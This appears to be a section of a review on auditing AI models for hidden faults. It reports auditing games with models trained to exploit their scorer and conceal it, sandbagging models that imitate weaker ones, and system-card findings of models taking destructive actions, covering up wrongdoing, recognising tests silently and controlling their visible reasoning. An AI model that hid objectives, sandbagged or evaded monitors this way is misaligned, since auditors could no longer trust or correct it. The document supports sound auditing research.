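In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and used feature dictionaries, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it can't show how much the weights contributed,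 because searching the training data might have been enough.

A later contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was much harder for the auditors. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance by giving wrong answers to questions about weapons. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

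In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on double negatives.

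In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. So fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, which is still useful to an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

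The demonstration had to come from a test where the models were sandbagging, because training on other tests did not restore their performance on the sandbagged ones. An auditor who recovers a model's full ability in chemistry, for example, cannot assume that its computer security results now reflect what it can do.

### Which tools help an automated auditor?

People can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They taught each version its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

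The auditor could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as successful if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
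| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools overall were black-box, and white-box tools helped in only one of the four groups of models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, the rate changed by about a point. After the stronger training, the auditor's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

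The advantage of the black-box tools came mostly from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. Without it, the same techniques were no better than chat. The white-box tools may also have lacked good inputs, since several read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The result therefore partly reflects how well the researchers set up each tool. The most successful techniques also require control over the raw text the model receives. Ordinary chat products don't offer this, so an outside auditor may have to ask the developer for it.

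Individual cases show that a model's internals can give an auditor useful clues. In one group of models, the auditor found scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat, 8 with a feature dictionary and 15 with the best black-box tools. In another case, the dictionary highlighted features about programming competitions, which were closely related to the hidden habit of cheating on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering the models towards honesty hindered the auditor, because they reported faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated them.

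### When asking would have been enough

A white-box tool can look useful only because nobody tried the right prompt. Suppose a feature dictionary reveals that a screening model rejects people who graduated before 2000. If prompting the model would have revealed the same reason, the dictionary added nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* and present an experiment designed to remove it.

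Researchers fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned no explanation, and others learned a confident explanation based on the wrong fields. An auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions plus the output of at most one tool and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then used the proposed rule to predict the model's other decisions.

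A short inequality shows what a tool can add. Write *D* for the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* for the model's explanation and *W* for the tool's output. If *A* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information,

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the mutual information between *W* and the model's decision in a new case, given *D*, *V* and the case itself. It measures how much the tool adds to what the auditor could already have worked out. If *I* is zero, so is the gain. If it is 0.005 nats, a standard unit of information, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. The left-hand side means that extra evidence never hurts an ideal auditor, who can ignore it. The auditor in AuditBench was not ideal, so it could do worse with more tools.

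The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| What the auditor saw | Model explains correctly | Model gives no trained explanation | Model explains wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and gradient scores | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

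When the model explained itself correctly, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When it gave no explanation or a wrong one, gradients helped, and so did *relevance patching*, a refined way of estimating how much each field contributed to the decision. Feature dictionaries, circuit tracing and a method that translates activations into words gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. Relevance patching scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, while the word-translation scores depended more on which field it was than on whether the model used it.

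The gains are modest. For rules that used four fields, relevance patching was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% using the decisions alone and about 50% by guessing. It was better at identifying which fields mattered than at finding the exact rule. It helped most when the auditor had seen few decisions, leading by about 10 points after three.

This set-up disadvantages black-box testing in one respect, because the ten cases were random and the auditor could not choose its own. With a real screening model, an auditor could change only the graduation year, as the hiring studies did with names. This is usually the simpler test if the auditor can easily run many queries and already suspects a particular fact.

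### How far planted faults resemble real ones

These experiments are good evidence about which tools work on planted faults, but weaker evidence about what would happen in an audit of a leading commercial model. Pando's models are tiny by current standards and work with ten labelled fields. AuditBench used larger models, but one fairly small model did all the auditing, and a stronger one might make better use of a noisy tool. The sandbagging contest had one team of auditors and a red team that trained its models specifically to fool them.

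Planting a fault by narrow fine-tuning may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. If so, even the modest results for white-box tools in AuditBench could be too optimistic. But a developer knows its own model and can spend months refining its tools, which no outside auditor in these experiments could do.

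Developers' own audits provide some evidence from real models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. A transcript may not show whether the model misunderstood its permissions or knowingly exceeded them, and these faults need different fixes.

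Anthropic also examines its models' internals to check whether its behavioural tests are believable. Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested but did not always write this in its reasoning, so auditors who relied on that reasoning would have undercounted these cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested and reran its behavioural audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar work, along with analyses of destructive actions and two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing.

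A model's written reasoning may become less reliable as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Models answered somewhat more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but newer models no longer did so in their visible reasoning.

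Pando suggests that internal evidence is most useful in this situation, when a model's own account is missing or wrong. But the developer chose the methods, ran the analyses and decided what to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the work without similar access, and AuditBench shows that such methods can produce false leads.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to use if readers know what the auditors could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which combine how much access auditors have, how much time they have and how much they rely on the company's word. The paper's cost figures are very rough estimates.

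| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, word probabilities, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated prompting, and undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, safety documents, records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
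| 3, high | Several years | Full internals and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for companies with leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors had already run early trials of level 1 when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Its authors thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily in the research needed.

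The higher levels mainly protect against what the proposal calls *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, auditors might examine the main public model while the company uses a riskier version internally. The company might also add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. At level 2, auditors compare statistical signatures of the models' outputs to check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

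Even a level 4 audit of the developer might not test an employer's screening software. But if 10,000 firms build on a model, a $1 million audit costs only $100 per firm, which leaves them money to test their own products.

### Secure access and the objections to it

Developers have good reason to protect model weights, since a thief could run the model without safeguards and a competitor could save years of work. Casper and colleagues therefore propose that auditors run white-box tests through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could receive a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and send the finished code to run on the real one.

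Keeping the weights on the server doesn't remove the risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and that activations and gradients may reveal more. Casper and colleagues agree that some outputs could let someone reconstruct weights, but say that sharing a small subset of the weights might be harmless. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else settle the dispute.

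Some tests need more freedom than an interface can offer, and auditors could run these on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties would discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

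A secure environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep each side's information from the other. The trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use, so the method has not yet been shown to be practical for large models.

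The other main objection is that audits take up skilled staff's time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can appoint one person to coordinate an audit and use standard terms instead of negotiating each time. They add that companies already volunteer for outside evaluations, so the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak, because a company that welcomes a week of black-box testing may still reasonably refuse to give auditors access to its weights for a month.

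Time can matter as much as the type of access. The EU's voluntary code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to design new ones or investigate a strange result, so even access to the weights would be of limited use.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary or security-sensitive details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports that Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards fear that evaluators who work and socialise with employees will become reluctant to criticise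 them. Both also distrust the power to redact because Anthropic would decide what counts as sensitive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would address the first problem with waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and rules on disclosing financial ties. An independent body could settle disputes about redactions. None of these measures gives an outsider the developer's everyday knowledge of its systems, which is the main reason to embed evaluators.

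### Matching the method to the question

It generally makes sense to start by testing behaviour and add internal evidence where a specific doubt remains. Yoo's experiment with audit reports supports this order. When the auditor model had the policy passage and only internal evidence, its reports scored 3.25 out of 5 for grounding in the passage, compared with 4.52 when it had ordinary textual evidence. With both kinds of evidence, the reports scored 4.50, and reviewers rated them slightly more useful than those based on textual evidence alone, though the auditor still misused some of the internal evidence.

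For each question, the table lists the method likely to answer it with the fewest resources. The entries on hidden abilities and unknown behaviours are the least certain because they rely on experiments with planted faults.

| Audit question | Cheapest method likely to be enough | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this product treat older applicants worse? | Pairs of applications that differ only in signs of age | Black-box, to the finished product |
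| Do several products reject the same people? | The same applications sent to every product | Black-box, to each product |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Ability tests in the best available set-up | Black-box, to a version without refusals or filters |
| How likely is one particular harmful reply? | Multiplying the probabilities of its words | Grey-box |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same test | Fine-tuning |
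| Does the model have a bad habit that nobody has thought of? | An auditor model with a helper that writes many varied prompts | Black-box, with control over the raw text |
| Which facts drive a decision, if the model's explanation may be false? | Changing one fact at a time, or gradient methods if queries are scarce | Black-box, or white-box for gradients |
| Does the same internal concept affect two uses? | Steering in both uses, with a random direction for comparison | White-box, possibly through a remote interface |
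| Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test? | Suppressing its internal signs of recognition and repeating the test | White-box |
| Is the audited model the one that customers use? | Comparing statistical signatures of the outputs | Queries to both versions |
| Did the developer look for this fault, and who decided to release the model anyway? | Reading test records and interviewing those responsible | Documents and staff |
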